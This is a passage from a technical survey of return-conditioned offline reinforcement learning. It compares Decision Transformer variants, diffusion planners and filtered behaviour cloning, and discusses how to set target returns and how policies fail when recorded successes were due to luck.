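Diffuser (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) generates a whole plan at once by *diffusion*. During training, a network learns to remove noise added to recorded trajectories. To plan, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps until a trajectory of states and actions remains. A second network predicts the plan's return, and at each step the program shifts the plan in the direction that raises this prediction. This approximates exponential tilting but uses the predicted return instead of the true one, so errors in the second network can also shift the plan.

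Ajay and colleagues' Decision Diffuser, from the same year, gives the desired return to the denoising network as an input and needs no separate return predictor. It generates only states, and another network infers the action that leads from each state to the next. A guidance weight controls how strongly the desired return shapes the plan.

These models can represent the future states in a plan, which is useful if the user wants to add constraints such as a place to avoid. But those states can also depend on good luck. For the ferry that is quick one day in ten, a model conditioned on the best return will generate a plan in which the ferry is quick. Replanning after each action lets the agent respond to a slow ferry only after it has boarded.

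Bhargava and colleagues left the Trajectory Transformer and diffusion out of their comparison, so it doesn't settle which approach works better. They say they did this because of the computation required, as each data point in their plots already took around 1,000 GPU hours or more.

### How the return enters the network

In the original design, the network receives a return-to-go for every past step as well as the current one. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the past ones are redundant. The difference between two successive returns-to-go is the reward between them, so at the stall, targets of 50 and then 40 show only that the first day's takings were 10. Past rewards add nothing if the observations and actions already contain everything relevant about the present state.

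Their model gives the transformer only observations and actions. The latest return-to-go enters afterwards, through *adaptive layer normalisation*. This step standardises the transformer's output vector h and then rescales and shifts each component by amounts that depend on the return R:

new vector = γ(R) × standardised h + β(R)

A single linear layer computes γ and β. The average score over nine locomotion datasets rises from 75.0 to 82.6, but almost half of the total gain comes from one dataset, where the score rises from 68.3 to 99.4.

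Most of the improvement seems to come from the way the latest return enters the network. Wang and colleagues instead attribute it to less scattered attention once the redundant tokens are gone, but when they kept the original architecture and masked the old return tokens, the average rose by only about 0.4 points. The change may help because the return now acts directly on the vector that determines the action, whereas before it was one token among dozens.

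*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same group, suggests that past returns are not always redundant. The group tested models that inject the return into the state before or after the transformer. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, where small movements can cause large jumps in reward, adaptive layer normalisation worked poorly. Cross-attention, which in their version uses the whole recent sequence of returns, worked best. Their explanation is that a jump in reward can mark an event that the state describes badly, such as the hand gaining a grip. Past returns would then help the model as observations, even though it doesn't need them as targets.

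The paper reports an average of 53.1 on six robot-hand datasets, using the best-scoring variant for each dataset, compared with 32.2 for the Decision Transformer. The best single variant averages 48.3, which is still a large improvement. The locomotion scores in the two papers are identical, so they count as one result.

Removing the return tokens also cuts attention computation to 4/9 of what it was, because this computation grows with the square of the sequence length and each step now has two tokens instead of three. This figure leaves out the computation that the injection adds.

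Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *DT-JEPA* that very different futures can have the same return, so conditioning on the return gives the model little information about what the agent should do next. Their model instead predicts a vector that summarises the likely future and conditions the action on that vector. This training uses no rewards, so it can include data that nobody has scored, but it doesn't teach the model to prefer good futures to bad ones. A later stage of training does so using a value estimate for the new task, which reintroduces a reliance on value estimates.

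### Comparison with value-based methods

Bhargava and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with CQL and behaviour cloning under varied conditions, with five training runs for each result. The table gives some of their averages. Locomotion scores use the usual scale, where 100 is an expert's score, and robot-arm scores are success rates in per cent.

| Data | Decision Transformer | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
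|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Locomotion, total reward at the end | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated data, reward at every step | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, machine-generated data, reward at the end | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, one skilled human operator, reward at the end | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |

Moving all the reward to the last step hardly affects the Decision Transformer, because the return at the start stays the same, but it halves CQL's locomotion score. This is partly because CQL has to pass values back from the last step to the earlier ones. Part of the drop may also come from the test's design, because the final reward depends on everything the robot did, but the state doesn't record how much it has earned so far. The same state can therefore have very different values. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge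 that the change may break the assumption that the state contains all relevant information.

Results also depended on the amount and quality of data. On locomotion data with reward at every step, CQL reached its best score with about the top 5% of trajectories, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes hurt CQL but never the Decision Transformer. With a small set of good human demonstrations, plain behaviour cloning beat both.

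Chen and colleagues conjecture that the Decision Transformer needs no built-in conservatism because it cannot exploit errors in a value estimate. Its steady performance in these tests fits the conjecture. CQL performed better on ordinary locomotion data, which shows that a sufficiently conservative value method can also control those errors, at least on some tasks.

The study is only weak evidence about luck, because Bhargava and colleagues added random noise to the actions only when they tested the finished models. The training environments were deterministic, so the training data contained no lucky transitions for conditioning to select. In the tests, all three methods lost a similar amount of performance when the noise was moderate and the training data good. With heavier noise and poorer data, CQL lost the least. Deterministic benchmarks were the norm, and according to *You Can't Count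 on Luck* (2022), nobody had yet thoroughly tested methods of this family in environments that involve chance.

### Comparison with imitating the best trajectories

*Filtered behaviour cloning* discards low-return trajectories and imitates the rest. Keeping the best 10% is a direct form of threshold conditioning, with the threshold at the 90th percentile of recorded returns. The trained policy needs no target return at run time.

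Chen and colleagues ran this comparison in 2021. Across eight datasets of middling quality, cloning the best 10% averaged 56.7 and the Decision Transformer 56.1. The Atari results were very different (see the last column of the Atari table), because there was so little data that discarding 90% left too few examples. Chen and colleagues conclude that their model benefits from training on all the trajectories, even those far from the target. They also point out that finding the best percentage requires trials in the environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

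Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, tested settings with reward only at the end, where Bhargava and colleagues had recommended the Decision Transformer. They fixed the filtering percentage at 10 for all the locomotion datasets and used a plain feedforward network. Filtered cloning averaged 78.2 on locomotion, compared with 75.4 for the Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of the nine datasets. On two robot-arm tasks, where they kept only successful trajectories, the success rates were 89% and 86%.

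These leads are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the two methods seem to perform about equally well. But filtered cloning used a network with about half as many parameters and trained in about a third of the time. Omori and colleagues conclude that the Decision Transformer is not preferable when rewards are sparse, and they suspect, based on other researchers' results, that the same is true when rewards are frequent.

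The Decision Transformer has the least advantage over cloning filtered trajectories when rewards are sparse. If all the reward comes at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every step and only labels the whole trajectory as good or bad, as a filter does. When rewards arrive throughout, the return-to-go can also distinguish the good and bad parts of a trajectory. Suppose a robot runs well for the first half of an episode and stumbles through the second. Its total return may be high enough to pass the filter, and cloning then imitates the stumbling as well. A return-conditioned model is given a low return-to-go in the second half, so it learns to associate the stumbling with low returns.

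There is also some evidence that the discarded trajectories are useful. When Omori and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered locomotion data, its average score fell from 75.4 to 72.9. This difference is also small compared with the variation between runs, but it agrees with the Atari results.

Filtering avoids one risk of numerical targets, that a user will request a return the data don't contain. But it still keeps gambles that succeeded by luck.

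### Joining parts of different trajectories

Suppose a cyclist has recorded two trips to work. Both cross the same bridge, and the reward is minus the number of minutes taken.

| Trip | Home to bridge | Bridge to office | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | towpath, 10 minutes | high street, 30 minutes | −40 |
| Tuesday | ring road, 25 minutes | park, 10 minutes | −35 |

The best route combines the towpath from Monday's route with the park from Tuesday's, joining them at the bridge, for a return of −20. Combining good parts of different trajectories like this is called *stitching*.

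A value method finds the route by working backwards. From the bridge, the best option is the park, so the bridge has a value of −10. The towpath then has a value of −10 − 10 = −20 and the ring road −25 − 10 = −35. The method therefore chooses the towpath, even though nobody has ever ridden the towpath and the park on the same day.

Filtered cloning keeps Tuesday's trip, and the resulting policy takes 35 minutes. With a target of −35, a return-conditioned model takes the ring road and does no better. With a target of −40, it takes the towpath, but then it reaches the bridge with a remaining target of −30 and takes the high street.

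The user could ask for a return of −20, but neither trip has that return from home, so the model has to extrapolate. The limited trend in the data favours the wrong route, because the higher return from home goes with the ring road. The towpath has a poor label because of what the cyclist did later. This is the same limitation as in the chess sacrifice, where an action's label also depends on the behaviour policy's later choices.

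History can make the problem worse. If the model does choose the towpath and reaches the bridge with a return-to-go of −10, the target matches Tuesday's trip but the history matches Monday's. A network that has learned to infer from the history which policy it is imitating may then continue down the high street.

More data can solve the problem if the recorded cyclist sometimes combines the two good halves. If he chose at random on each side of the bridge, a quarter of his trips would take 20 minutes, and conditioning on a return of −20 would work. But with ten such choices, he would get them all right on only one trip in 1,024, and with twenty, on about one in a million. A value method needs only enough examples of each stretch of road, provided it can estimate their values accurately.

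Wang and colleagues' first paper lists three repairs. The Q-learning Decision Transformer learns values from the data and uses them to replace returns-to-go that are too low. Monday's −40 at home can become −20, and asking for −20 then leads to the towpath. The Waypoint Transformer generates intermediate targets, which can direct the model to the bridge first and then to the office. The Elastic Decision Transformer varies how much history the network uses. At the bridge, it can drop the record of Monday's first half and continue as if it had arrived on Tuesday.

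Shortening the history helps only once the cyclist has reached the bridge, because it leaves the misleading labels at home unchanged. Relabelling corrects those labels but depends on a value estimate. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a different variant that uses value estimates to guide the model averages 84.1 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 75.0 for the original. Those averages don't show how much of the gain comes from stitching.

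Using value estimates brings back some of the old risk. If Tuesday's ride through the park took 10 minutes only because a usually locked gate was open, relabelling gives Monday's trip a return that reflects the same luck.

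## Setting the target return

A trained return-conditioned model needs a target return each time it runs, and it can perform well or badly depending on the target. A low target leads to ordinary behaviour, while one that is too high takes the model outside the range of its training data.

### Numbers, percentiles and predictions

The simplest target is a fixed number, such as an expert's return. This works if the user knows what return an expert would get, but in a new task they often don't.

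A user can set the target from the data alone by choosing a percentile of the recorded returns. If the target is the 90th percentile, one recorded trajectory in ten did at least that well. But a percentile of the whole dataset can be wrong for a particular starting point. If most of a cyclist's recorded trips start near the office, the 90th percentile may be out of reach for a trip that starts in the next village.

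The program can also draw a target from the model's own predictions. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one transformer on 41 Atari games, and it predicts the return-to-go as well as the action. At every step, the program draws a target R with probability proportional to

P(R | history) × exp(κ × (R − R_low) ÷ (R_high − R_low))

and then draws an action for that target. P is the model's prediction, R_low and R_high are the limits of the return scale, and κ sets how strongly the rule favours high returns. Lee and colleagues used a scale from −20 to 100 and a κ of 10, so every extra 12 points multiplies a target's weight by about 2.7.

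The program draws targets that are high but plausible. Suppose the model predicts returns of 10, 20 and 30 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The program draws them as targets 33%, 38% and 29% of the time. If the model also gave a return of 90 a probability of one in a million, the program would still draw it less than 0.1% of the time.

If the predictions are accurate, this is exponential tilting with λ = 12, and it is biased towards gambles in the same way. But drawing a new target at each step does avoid the failure at the strawberry stall, where the remaining target fell to zero while there was still a crate to sell.

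Lee and colleagues' model reached 126% of human performance on a trimmed average across the games, compared with 101% for the data it learned from. They trained only one model at full size. They found it necessary to tilt the target return toward high values because the data mixed good and bad play.

### Guidance weights

Another option is to leave the target alone and strengthen its effect. *Classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans introduced for diffusion models in 2022, compares a network's prediction given the target with its prediction given no target. The network can make both because its developers leave the target out of some training examples. The guided policy is

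log π_w(a | s) = log π(a | s) + w × [log π(a | s, g) − log π(a | s)] + constant

where w is the guidance weight and the constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. By Bayes' rule, the bracket equals the logarithm of P(g | s, a) ÷ P(g | s), so for an exact model the formula becomes

π_w(a | s) ∝ β(a | s) × P(g | s, a)^w

A weight of 0 gives the behaviour policy and a weight of 1 gives ordinary conditioning. As the weight rises above 1, the policy concentrates on the action most likely to lead to the target, and the behaviour policy has less influence on which action is chosen.

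Guidance can correct a weakness of ordinary conditioning. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the behaviour policy takes the good action 1% of the time, and conditioning on success raises that to only 50%. A guidance weight of 2 raises it to 99% and increases the average return from 0.5 to 0.98.

The weight amplifies bad preferences as much as good ones. If one action reaches an extreme target 2% of the time and another 1%, the first gains an advantage of 2 to 1 at a weight of 1 and 256 to 1 at a weight of 8, even if its average return is much worse. The same happens if the two chances are equal but the network overestimates one by a factor of two.

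### Targets above the recorded returns

If no recorded trajectory reached the target return, Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero for the action probabilities, so two networks that fit the data equally well can output completely different actions.

A target can also leave the data's range during an episode. Suppose the strawberry seller sets a target of £60, sells three crates at £10 in the first two days and has one left on the last morning. The remaining target is £30, but the last crate can bring in at most £20. The feedforward network from *RvS* can receive targets even further outside the data's range, because its input is the remaining target divided by the number of steps left. A shortfall near the end of an episode therefore produces a very high target for each remaining step.

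In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) raised the target return above the highest return recorded in each of three datasets from a simulated walking robot. The Decision Transformer's performance levelled off on all three. The RvS network still performed well on the two better datasets, but its performance collapsed on the third. That dataset is the training history of a middling agent, and most of its trajectories have low returns.

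The Decision Transformer may tolerate high target returns because its attention layers can give almost no weight to an unfamiliar return token. The RvS network receives the state and return as one input, so it cannot ignore the return in this way. A test of this explanation joined the state and return into a single token in the Decision Transformer, and its performance then also fell quickly at high targets. The original model's performance therefore seems to level off because the target loses its influence, not because the model has learned what is achievable.

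Nguyen and colleagues also set the target to an expert's return on nine locomotion datasets. The table gives some of the scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. CWBC (ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning) is their fix.

| Data | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, one middling policy | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
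| Walker, training history | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Hopper, training history | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 |

On HalfCheetah's training history, setting the target return to expert level made the RvS network perform slightly worse than random. The same kind of target worked well on Hopper, so a target above the returns in the data doesn't always cause performance to collapse.

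CWBC samples high-return trajectories more often during training and adds a loss term for roughly the top 5% of trajectories. This term raises their returns by a random amount, to at least the highest return in the dataset, and penalises the network if its actions then differ from the recorded ones. The network therefore learns to imitate the best recorded trajectories when the target return is too high. Sampling high-return trajectories more often did not prevent the collapse on its own.

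A simpler fix is to cap the target at the highest recorded return, but that can still be too high. Of the few targets that Nguyen and colleagues tried for the RvS network, the best was 0.8 times that maximum on one walker dataset and 1.0 times on the other two. A cap also rules out useful extrapolation, which sometimes occurs. Chen and colleagues report that their model could exceed the best recorded return on the Atari game Seaquest. Nguyen and colleagues report the same for CWBC on Seaquest and Qbert, with targets of five times the recorded maximum. The data for both games come from poor play, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

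### Requested and achieved returns

In 2021, Chen and colleagues plotted the returns their model achieved against the returns requested and found a high correlation on every task. The match was almost perfect on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. Later tests have been less favourable.

*Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (Tanaka, Abe and colleagues, 2024) tested seven evenly spaced targets between the bottom and top 5% of recorded returns, so none required extrapolation. It measured error as the average gap between requested and achieved return, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. A model that always achieved 50 would have an error of about 29.

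| Data | Decision Transformer | Return-Aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, training history | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| HalfCheetah, one middling policy | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Average of 12 robot datasets | 19.5 | 10.8 |
| Pong | 20.4 | 10.4 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

The Decision Transformer follows its target fairly well on HalfCheetah's training history, as Chen and colleagues had found. With data from a single policy, neither model does better than one that ignores the target. This may be partly because one policy's returns usually span a narrow range, which the scale stretches to 100.

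On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the Decision Transformer overshot all its targets. The remaining target fell almost steadily and ended far below zero because the robot kept collecting reward long after reaching the requested total. Tanaka and colleagues found that the first attention layer gave most of its weight to states and very little to returns. This would explain why the model follows achievable targets poorly, and it may also be why impossibly high targets do no harm.

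Their version gives the returns a separate attention layer and uses the returns to rescale and shift the other tokens, much like the adaptive layer normalisation that Wang and colleagues later used. Each change reduced the error on its own, and combining them reduced it most.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, swept targets from the benchmark's minimum return to its maximum, a range that extends far beyond the returns in some of the datasets. They measured the root-mean-square gap between target and achieved return, which gives large misses extra weight. The gap averaged 21.4 over nine locomotion datasets for the Decision Transformer, 18.6 for the Return-Aligned version and 9.0 for their own model, Q-ALIGN DT.

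Part of this gap is unavoidable if a model cannot reach the highest targets. Suppose the targets are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A model that always scores 43 would have an error of about 30, and one that followed the target perfectly up to 43 and then levelled off would still have an error of about 25. The Decision Transformer scores 42.6 on HalfCheetah data from a single policy, with an error of 29.2, so its target has hardly any effect. Q-ALIGN DT scores 65.3 on the same data, with an error of 12.4. Perfect tracking up to 65.3 would give an error of about 12, so the model seems to follow its target closely up to the highest score it can reach.

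Q-ALIGN DT uses a learned value estimate to train the policy to choose actions with higher estimated values when given higher target returns. During training, it raises or lowers the target and compares the estimated values of the actions chosen before and after the change. It adds a penalty if the higher target leads to the action with the lower estimated value. The penalty applies only when the order is wrong, which limits how far the policy can exploit overestimated values.

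Yang and Zhang prove that, if the data cover all actions, their policy approaches the action with the highest estimated value as the target grows without limit. At high targets, the method therefore becomes a form of value maximisation and can exploit errors in the estimates. QT, another model in their comparison, also favours actions with high estimated values, but at every target. Its average score is 89.8, compared with 76.2 for the Decision Transformer, but its error of 34.2 is the largest of all the models.

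### How much data a target needs

*Return coverage* is the probability that the behaviour policy reaches the target return from a given state. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use it to bound the loss from training on finite data. If π_f is the exactly conditioned policy and π̂_f the learned one, their theorem states that

average return of π_f − average return of π̂_f ≤ (C_f ÷ α_f) × H² × √(2L)

The terms are:

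- **L** is the expected training loss, measured as the average KL divergence between the exact policy and the network's policy. The average runs over states and returns in proportion to how often they occur under the behaviour policy.
- **α_f** is the lowest return coverage in any state. If the target return follows one visit to a state in a thousand, errors at that target make up only a thousandth of that state's loss. The network can then have a low loss and still be badly wrong at the one return the user wants.
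- **C_f** is the occupancy mismatch. It limits how many times more often the exact policy visits any state than the behaviour policy does. If the recorded cyclists spend 1% of their steps on a bridge and the conditioned policy spends 20%, C_f must be at least 20.
- **H** is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode. It appears squared because a longer episode has more steps at which to make a mistake and more reward to lose after each one. The theorem assumes that the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

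With a horizon of 20, no policy can lose more than 20, so a bound above 20 gives no information. If C_f is 1 and the return coverage is 0.5, L must be below about 0.0003 for the bound to be useful. With a return coverage of 0.01, L must be below about 0.0000001, which is 2,500 times smaller. The theorem is too loose to predict a real network's score, but it shows what makes a target hard to learn.

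In this analysis, the part of the error bound that depends on the number of trajectories is inversely proportional to the fourth root of that number, so halving this part takes 16 times as much data. The theorem compares the learned policy only with the policy given by exact return conditioning, which may itself perform badly if outcomes involve chance.

Filtered behaviour cloning has a similar bound, in which coverage is the probability of reaching *at least* the threshold return. This condition is easier to satisfy than matching an exact return, but the method learns only from the trajectories it keeps.

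### An example that needs ten billion episodes

Return coverage can be tiny even in a deterministic environment. In an example by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the agent first chooses between two paths. On the good path, each correct action earns 1, and the behaviour policy chooses the correct action one time in ten. On the poor path, each correct action earns 0.5, and the behaviour policy chooses the correct action half the time. After a wrong action, the agent earns nothing more.

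A return of 3 requires three correct actions on the good path, with probability 1 in 1,000, and six on the poor path, with probability 1 in 64. Conditioning on a return of 3 therefore favours the poor path. So does conditioning on any other whole-number target that both paths can reach, and higher targets favour it more strongly.

Only a target above H/2 favours the good path, because the poor path cannot earn that much. To reach such a target, the behaviour policy has to take the unlikely correct action more than H/2 times in a row, which happens with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2). At a horizon of 20, this probability is at most one in ten billion, so a dataset would need at least ten billion episodes to contain one example on average.

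A value method can learn from much shorter pieces of experience. If the behaviour policy chooses each path half the time, about one episode in 20 contains a correct action on the good path. A few dozen episodes are enough for the method to learn that this action earns 1 and can be repeated, as long as it treats each step as the same situation.

A neural network might avoid this problem by generalising from low returns to high ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this on a task where a point moves around a plane towards a central goal. The data came from a random walk that drifted towards the top right. In one version, the goal gave a reward of 1 per step, but a larger ring around it gave −1. Walks that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so positive returns were very rare. The return-conditioned models never learned to achieve a positive return.

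Return-conditioned models did well when the ring was replaced with a reward that rose steadily towards the goal, though IQL, a value method, still did better. The goal was the same, but now even low returns contained information about where it was. Whether a network can extrapolate therefore depends partly on how the designer spreads out the reward.

### Targets for generated designs

The same trade-off occurs when a diffusion model generates an image or a molecule for a target reward. *Support* here means the set of outputs the data's source could produce. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) derives an upper bound on the gap between the target reward and the average reward of the generated samples, and splits that bound into three parts.

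One part comes from errors in the learned reward function, which the method uses to label data. The second comes from errors within the support and includes a distribution-shift term that depends on the target. Below a certain target, the data cover the requested outputs well, and this part grows only linearly with the target. The third comes from samples outside the support, such as molecules that could not exist.

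*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) gives a bound for models that condition on the reward directly. Conditioning this way removes the need for a separate reward estimate, but the bound still contains a distribution-shift term. Because the bound is an upper limit, a large distribution-shift term means that the model may miss the target but doesn't prove that it will.

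In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) trained a small language model to write molecules as text, matching stated values of up to 25 properties, such as weight and solubility-related measures. For each of 24 reward functions, they then requested the property values that would give the highest reward.

This direct request worked best on average, but on four reward functions it did worse than both reinforcement learning and the paper's form of guidance. Those functions rewarded a high value of one property and a low value of another, although the two normally rise together. Such combinations were rare in the training data, so a request can be outside the data's range even if each of its values is common.

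Their guidance method doesn't need to know the best combination. It takes a sample of property descriptions y from real molecules and adjusts the probability of each possible next token x:

log probability of x = log π(x) + γ × average over y of r(y) × [log π(x | y) − log π(x)] + constant

Here r(y) is the reward for description y, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and γ is the guidance weight. The method raises the probability of tokens typical of descriptions with above-average reward and lowers it for tokens typical of descriptions with below-average reward. This approximates tilting the model towards tokens with a high expected reward. The main drawback is that the network must run an extra time for every description at every token.

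Raising γ from 1 to 2 increased the reward somewhat, but 4 and 8 gave no further gain. One likely reason is that Peysakhovich and Berman allowed only tokens from the set making up 95% of the original model's probability, which keeps the output close to familiar text whatever the value of γ. Reinforcement learning had no such restriction, and for some reward functions it scored higher than the best combination they found, with valid molecules very unlike the training data. They say it is unclear whether this is legitimate optimisation or exploitation of the reward function.

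### Sweeping the target

If trials are possible, the user can choose a target return by testing a range of values. The user starts at an ordinary return, runs the model many times at each target and plots the average achieved return against the requested one. The user then picks the highest target before the achieved return falls clearly below the requested one.

For example, a sweep at the strawberry stall might give these results:

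| Target | Recorded trajectories at or above it, out of 1,000 | Average achieved |
|---|---|---|
| £30 | 800 | £31 |
| £40 | 450 | £40 |
| £50 | 120 | £48 |
| £60 | 9 | £47 |
| £70 | 0 | £33 |

The user would choose £50, since a shortfall of £2 could easily be noise. A target of £60 earns no more money and relies on nine recorded trajectories, and performance collapses at £70.

If the achieved return had kept rising past £50, but more slowly than the target, a higher target would earn more. Stopping where the achieved return starts to fall behind the target gives up this gain, but keeps to the range where the model has been shown to achieve the return the user asks for. If the achieved return is the same at every target, the target has no effect, and imitating the best trajectories would be simpler.

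The achieved return can also fall short when the target is well within the range of returns in the data. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble, a target of 3 led to an average return of 0.75, although the gamble often returned 3 in the data. The plot shows this kind of shortfall if there are enough runs to average out luck, but it cannot show that the reward measure is faulty, because it uses the same measure.

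A sweep over target returns can take many episodes. Tanaka and colleagues ran 100 for each of seven targets, or 700 for every trained robot model. Nguyen and colleagues object to tuning the target this way because it requires the trials that offline learning is meant to avoid. If trials are impossible, the user can count how many recorded trajectories reached each return from similar starting states, and choose a target that many of them reached. This ensures that the model has examples to learn from, but the count includes trajectories that reached the target by luck.

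## Checking whether the policy relies on luck

A policy can miss its target return even when thousands of recorded trajectories reached it. If those trajectories reached it through luck, the policy will repeat their actions without getting the same lucky outcomes. More data and a larger network don't solve this, because the model can imitate the trajectories perfectly and still fall short.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba demonstrate the problem with a gambling task in *You Can't Count on Luck*. The agent chooses once among three actions, and the behaviour policy takes each a third of the time. The safe action always pays 1. Half the time, a small gamble also pays 1, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. A large gamble never pays exactly 1 and averages −5.

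Among the recorded trajectories with a return of 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the small gamble and won. A policy that clones these trajectories averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17. This is better than cloning the whole record, which averages −2.17, but always taking the safe action would have earned the target return of 1. A larger dataset would contain the same proportions, so the result would not change.

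Russo attributes failures like this to selecting trajectories by one criterion (here, a return of exactly 1) but judging the policy by another (its average return).

### Which goals a policy can reach reliably

A goal can be any property of a trajectory, such as its return or its final state. Paster and colleagues prove that a conditioned policy reaches a goal every time if, and only if, knowing that a trajectory reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment's chance events turned out. In symbols, the condition at every step is

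P(next state | history) = P(next state | history, goal reached)

where the history contains all the states and actions so far.

A return of 1 fails this condition in the gambling task. The small gamble wins half the time overall, but every time among the trajectories with a return of 1. In a deterministic environment, every goal meets the condition because the history determines the next state.

The proof has two directions. If the condition holds, the environment responds to the policy's actions just as it did in the recorded trajectories that reached the goal. The policy copies the actions of those trajectories, so running it produces the same mix of trajectories, all of which reach the goal. Conversely, if the policy always reaches the goal, learning that it did so rules out no possible outcome, so the chance events keep their ordinary probabilities.

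The theorem assumes unlimited data, an exact fit and a policy that takes the whole history as input. An earlier version let the policy use only the current state, but Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) gave a counter-example in *Dichotomy of Control*. Paster and colleagues then corrected the theorem, and they report that policies without memory still work well in practice.

### How much randomness is too much

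Reaching a goal every time is a strict standard. Brandfonbrener and colleagues instead bound how far a policy's average return can fall below its target when the environment is nearly deterministic:

target return − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the highest chance, at any step, that the reward or next state differs from the action's usual result, α is the return coverage from the start, and H is the number of steps. Each reward again lies between 0 and 1. The starting state can be random because the agent observes it before acting.

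The bound depends on the ratio of ε to α because a rare target is more likely to have needed a surprise. At most a share εH of the recorded H-step episodes contain a surprise. If only a share α of episodes reached the target, surprises could account for up to εH/α of the successes. With ten steps, a 1% chance of a surprise at each step and a return coverage of 10%, every success could have been lucky. The bound is then 12, which guarantees nothing because the policy can't miss a target of at most 10 by more than 10. Lowering the chance of a surprise to 0.01% per step reduces the bound to 0.12.

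A low error rate isn't enough on its own, as the earlier two-action example shows. The good action returns 1 with probability 1 − ε and the bad action does so with probability ε, but the behaviour policy takes the good action only a share ε of the time. The earlier version had an error rate of 0.01. With a rate of 0.1, the record looks like this:

| | Good action | Bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trajectories | 10% | 90% |
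| Chance of a return of 1 | 90% | 10% |
| Share of all trajectories that took the action and returned 1 | 9% | 9% |

With a target return of 1, the policy takes each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, although always taking the good action would earn 0.9. The only other return in the record is 0, and with that target the policy takes the bad action 99% of the time and earns 0.11 on average.

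The policy also earned 0.5 when the error rate was 0.01. The environment was ten times more predictable, but the return coverage fell from 18% to 2%, so the ratio of ε to α was almost the same. At an error rate of 0.1, the bound allows a shortfall of 0.76 and the actual shortfall is 0.5, so the bound is not very loose in this example.

### Labelling trajectories with average returns

Paster and colleagues repair the method with ESPER, an algorithm that groups trajectories with similar behaviour and relabels each one with its group's average return. In the gambling task, ESPER can group the trajectories by action, which gives labels of −5, −2.5 and 1. Only the safe action has a label of 1, so a policy with a target of 1 always takes it.

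In longer tasks, nobody can list the groups in advance, so ESPER has to learn them. One network reads a whole trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. A second network uses the cluster and the current state to predict the action, and a third uses the cluster and the history to predict the next state. The clustering network minimises

loss = −β₁ × log P(action | state, cluster) + β₂ × log P(next state | history, cluster)

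where β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each term. The first term favours clusters that help to predict what the agent did. The second penalises clusters that help to predict how the environment responded. If one cluster contained the winning gambles and another the losing ones, the third network could use the cluster to predict who won, and the loss would rise. The second term alone would allow a single cluster for everything, which is why the first is necessary.

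This training is *adversarial* because the third network learns to predict the next state while the clustering network learns to make that prediction harder. After clustering, another network learns the average return in each cluster. An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains on those averages instead of the original returns-to-go.

### Three tasks with real chance

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling task and two games. The gambling data came from 100,000 random choices.

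In Connect Four, a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The opponent plays perfectly except that, 20% of the time, it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. The agent moves first and can always win with perfect play. It can also try to stack four pieces in the rightmost column, which works only if the opponent doesn't block them. The dataset contains a million steps. Half of it came from a nearly perfect player and half from a player who always tried the stack.

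The third task was a short version of 2048, a puzzle in which the player merges matching tiles and a new tile appears at random after each move. The agent received a reward of 1 if it built a 128 tile and 0 otherwise. The data contained five million steps from a trained expert and a random player.

The table gives each method's average return, with the standard deviation over three training runs in brackets. The return-conditioned model and ESPER use the same transformer, and their scores are for the best target.

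| Method | Gambling | Connect Four | 2048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return conditioning | −0.02 (0.24) | 0.8 (0.07) | 0.57 (0.05) |
| ESPER | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.99 (0.03) | 0.81 (0.06) |
| CQL | 1.0 (0.0) | 0.61 (0.05) | 0.7 (0.09) |

The gambling result is close to the −0.17 that the calculation predicts, given the variation between runs. CQL solves this task because it estimates each action's average payoff.

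ESPER scored higher than return conditioning on Connect Four, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Paster and colleagues list 0.8 for return conditioning in their table but write in the text that it could not exceed 0.2, and a version with a feedforward network scored 0.24. If 0.8 is right, return conditioning did better than CQL on this game.

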